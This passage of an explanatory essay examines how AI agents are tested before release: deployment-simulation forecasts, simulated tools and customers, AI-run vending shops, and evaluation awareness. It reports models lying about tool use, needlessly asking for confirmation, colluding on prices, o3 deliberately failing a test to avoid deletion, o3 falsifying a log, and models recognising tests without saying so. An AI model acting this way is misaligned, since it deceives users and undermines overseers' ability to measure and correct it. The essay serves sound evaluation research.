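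The forecasts of actual rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
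|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI would have had warning from the first forecast that lying about tools was about to triple. The last forecast was 21 times too low and got the direction of change wrong. In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their automated search would have discovered this behavior before the model's release.

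Overall, the forecasts did not beat the simple guess that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. They were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was no better, largely because of the errors on made-up facts and calculator hacking. They did better on behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the "no change" guess in 8 of 11 cases, compared with 3 of 9 for the rest. But nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change that much, so a large predicted change is a good reason to investigate, but not a reliable measurement.

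### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real ChatGPT, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from after its own release. The total error is then a product:

forecast / real rate = (replay on old conversations / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / real rate)

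The first factor is the prefix error, named after the part of the conversation that the test keeps. The second is the environment error. Suppose that a behaviour really occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies, but 10 times in a replay of new conversations and 8 times in a replay of old ones. The prefix factor is 8/10 and the environment factor is 10/40, so the forecast is five times too low, mostly because of the environment error.

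The largest errors for GPT-5.4 followed this pattern. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their replays generated text through a different pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this, so forecasts for later models should show whether they were right. The prefix error, which corresponds to testing a car in the wrong mix of traffic, may be harder to remove because old conversations don't contain requests for things that only the new model can do.

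Deployment simulation also resembles an open-loop test, because the new model writes only one reply and no user answers it. The earlier replies came from the old model, so the test can miss failures that occur when the new model builds on its own mistakes. This was the main weakness of offline tests for steering networks. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That is reassuring for chat, but an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls has many more opportunities to build on its own mistakes.

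For now, according to OpenAI, these tests can't detect failures that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, which is another use of importance sampling.

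An auditor without access to OpenAI's data could use public conversations to get a rough idea of a model's risks, at least for chat. When the researchers repeated the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

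### Simulated tools

Testing an agent also requires supplying its tools. Giving an unreleased model live tools could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In 2026 some AI agents acted outside their test environments, so tests need containment.

Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate an agent's tools. They took about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, when it was running on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5, which had not yet been released, then redid the last part of each task while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses. To measure realism, they showed another program based on GPT-5.4 the real and simulated versions of a task and had it pick the real one.

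At first the simulated version fooled this judge only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator four resources: the record of the original task, a copy of the code in which it could run commands, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. With all four, the simulated version fooled the judge 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

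The simulator and the judge were the same model, so they may have had the same blind spots. Another experiment provides better evidence. GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks with simulated tools and misbehaved about as often as it had with the real ones. Both results apply only to tasks for which OpenAI had the complete code.

A response can also look right when the simulated system behind it is wrong. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds. For each call, seven language models received the data as stored before the call, the call itself and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's response and every change to the data. The correct answers came from running the code.

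The models predicted the resulting data correctly at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Their accuracy was 36% to 72% for calls that made one change and at most 4% for calls that made five. An agent would not notice many of these errors. When four of the models mispredicted the data after a call with three or more changes, they still gave exactly the right response in 50% to 64% of cases.

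Suppose the refund agent refunds $40 for a broken kettle, and the simulator responds "refund paid" but doesn't mark the order as refunded. A later search shows no refund, so the agent pays again, and the tester sees a fault that the real software might never have triggered. If the simulator instead fails to add the $40 to the day's total, the agent may exceed its daily cap without the tester noticing.

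The benchmark counts a whole prediction as wrong if one field is wrong, and some fields, such as the time of a transaction, can't be known without running the code. The main results also come from models answering without extended reasoning. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task predicted the data correctly in 45% of all 400 cases, compared with 42% for the best of the seven. Testers should therefore run the real code wherever they can, as the refund agent's sandbox does, and simulate only the systems they can't copy.

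### Simulated customers

In most sandboxes, a language model plays the customers. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, the model gets written instructions, such as to return a particular item, and talks to the agent as the customer. A program then checks whether the agent left the database in the expected state.

At Carnegie Mellon University, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people. They covered all 165 tasks and used the same agent, based on GPT-5.2, throughout. They then compared 31 simulated customers with the real people on an index from 0 to 100. It averages six scores: four for behaviour, one for how often the agent succeeds, and one for how the customers rate the agent. Each feature of behaviour gets

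score = 100 × 2 × (the smaller of the two rates) / (the sum of the two rates)

For example, people were polite in 15.3% of their messages, and a simulated customer based on GPT-4o was polite in 49.0%, which gives a score of 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0) ≈ 48.

The best simulated customer scored 76.0 on the index. People compared with other people scored 92.7, which is a more realistic target than 100. None of the four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or sound human scored above 67.2. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to make it more human, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 because some behaviours became less human, even though others became more so.

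Most of the general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people, but in 77.8% with the most favourable simulator. Simulated customers tend to give all their details at once and rarely get angry. A person is more likely to write "my kettle's broken" and leave the agent to ask for the order number.

The study also raises doubts about the oracle. Among the conversations that the program marked as failures, people rated 70.6% as successful, and among those it marked as passes, they rated 33% as unsuccessful or only partly successful. People's ratings aren't necessarily right, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the shop's policy forbids. But the program's verdict clearly doesn't measure whether customers get what they need.

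Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks, with an older agent based on GPT-4o. They had first run all 115 retail tasks with four different models playing the customer, and the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer could appear to improve an agent by several percentage points just by changing the simulated customer.

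With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. Seshadri and colleagues report that simulation made the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy. On the tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Part of this gap is probably a statistical artefact, because the study used the same five runs both to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs, which would make the task look impossible.

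That can't explain the differences between groups, because they all did tasks from the same pool. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second rate comes from only 22 people. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was also wider for speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 20.3 percentage points compared with 11.7. Differences between the countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

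Simulated customers can also mislead developers about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but 24% of those with people, who more often misunderstood something or left out part of the request. Some of the people's mistakes may come from the experiment, because participants in both studies were following written instructions, while real customers know what to ask for without them.

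### A simulated shop and real ones

AI agents have been tested at running a small shop both in simulation and in the real world. Vending-Bench, from the AI safety company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers. The model's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. A run takes about 2,000 turns, while the other benchmarks on an Andon Labs slide reproduced by AI Engineer (2026) take 175 or fewer.

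According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version of the benchmark added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, partly based on lessons from real vending machines. Andon Labs had seven such machines in the offices of AI and related companies by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the benchmark's simulated year.

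In a competitive version reported in August 2026, three models ran rival vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below a minimum price it had proposed. The $11,182 isn't directly comparable with the $63,000, since competition usually reduces profits.

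In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop, a small refrigerator with some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money over about a month. Claude turned down $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. For a day, it also claimed to be a person and said it would deliver goods in a blue blazer.

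A follow-up report under the same title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer Claude models, better tools and machines in three cities. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making Claude check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. But the employees had also grown tired of pressing it for discounts, so the environment had become easier. When Wall Street Journal reporters were the customers of another machine, they talked the AI into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

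A simulation could have reproduced some of the failures in Anthropic's shops more easily than others:

| What happened in the real shop | What a simulation would have needed to show it |
|---|---|
| Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost | Realistic wholesale prices |
| Employees talked it into discounts and free goods | Customers who keep pushing |
| It was ready to sign a contract for onions that a 1958 US law forbids | A customer with this idea, and an oracle that knows the law |
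| It offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage | A report of theft, and someone to hire |

The first two are easy to add once someone has thought of them. The last two are the kind of unknown, unsafe scenarios that car validation also tries to find, and here people found them by playing around. Anthropic concluded that simulations "only get you so far".

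Andon Labs has since opened Andon Market, a full-size shop in San Francisco with human staff and an AI manager called Luna. It opened in April 2026, according to *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026). In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own written policy and needed a reminder. In September the shop was losing money fast and had few customers, according to an account of a visit relayed by Slashdot. *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (Schäfer) also reports losses, but says the employees are content.

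These shops are good at revealing new kinds of failure but poor at measuring anything. Many new shops lose money, and Andon Market has no similar human-managed shop to compare it with. These accounts also don't pair a simulated run with a real one using the same model, goods and customers. Without such matched runs, which engineers use to qualify driving simulators, nobody can tell how well a Vending-Bench balance predicts a real profit.

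### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Obvious clues include an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete conversations to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. And they searched for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it:

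| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test in its reasoning | Reasons about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for deception and sabotage | almost 100% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Tests of ability, such as coding | 99% to 100% | 0% | 0.8% to 29% |

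The first measure shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it thinks about this while working. The second misses anything the model doesn't write down. The 26.8% also comes mostly from one test, in which the model could sabotage a safety evaluation. That test supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 conversations and had a rate of 44%. In 13 of the other 14 tests for deception and sabotage, the rate was 4% or less.

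Even so, replayed conversations look far more like real use to the model than conventional tests do. This is the best argument for deployment simulation, and it doesn't depend on how accurate the forecasts are.

There is evidence that awareness of being tested affects how models behave. In a study of metagaming, OpenAI reports that its o3 model sometimes wrote that a task looked like an alignment test, and that this influenced how often it misbehaved. The rate of such remarks in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training that was meant to improve o3's abilities and included no alignment tests. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. o3 worked out the right answers, then deliberately failed the test.

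A model may recognise a test without showing it. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between late in its capability training and its release, metagaming in this test fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its calculations. O'Brien cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The model may not have considered whether it was being tested until it was asked, so it isn't necessarily hiding anything.

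A braking controller doesn't cause this problem. It responds to speed and distance, so a test is valid if those inputs are realistic, and it makes no difference whether the car ahead is made of foam. For a language model, any sign that the situation is a test is one more input that can change what it does. Let a be the share of conversations that the model takes for tests. Then

measured failure rate = a × (failure rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (failure rate when it doesn't)

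Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of conversations when it suspects a test and in 1% when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of the test conversations, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the real rate is 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 0.96%, about five times the measured rate.

Noticing a test can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI notes that a model may correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the graders want it to obey a harmful instruction. Testers therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that it always improves behaviour. OpenAI also warns that penalising models for reasoning about whether they are being tested may only teach them to avoid detection.

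Agents tested on replayed conversations suspect a test about as often as they do in real use, but replays only cover situations that have already occurred. If no customer has ever offered the shop's agent a bribe, someone has to invent a conversation to test how it would respond, and the agent may notice that the conversation is invented.
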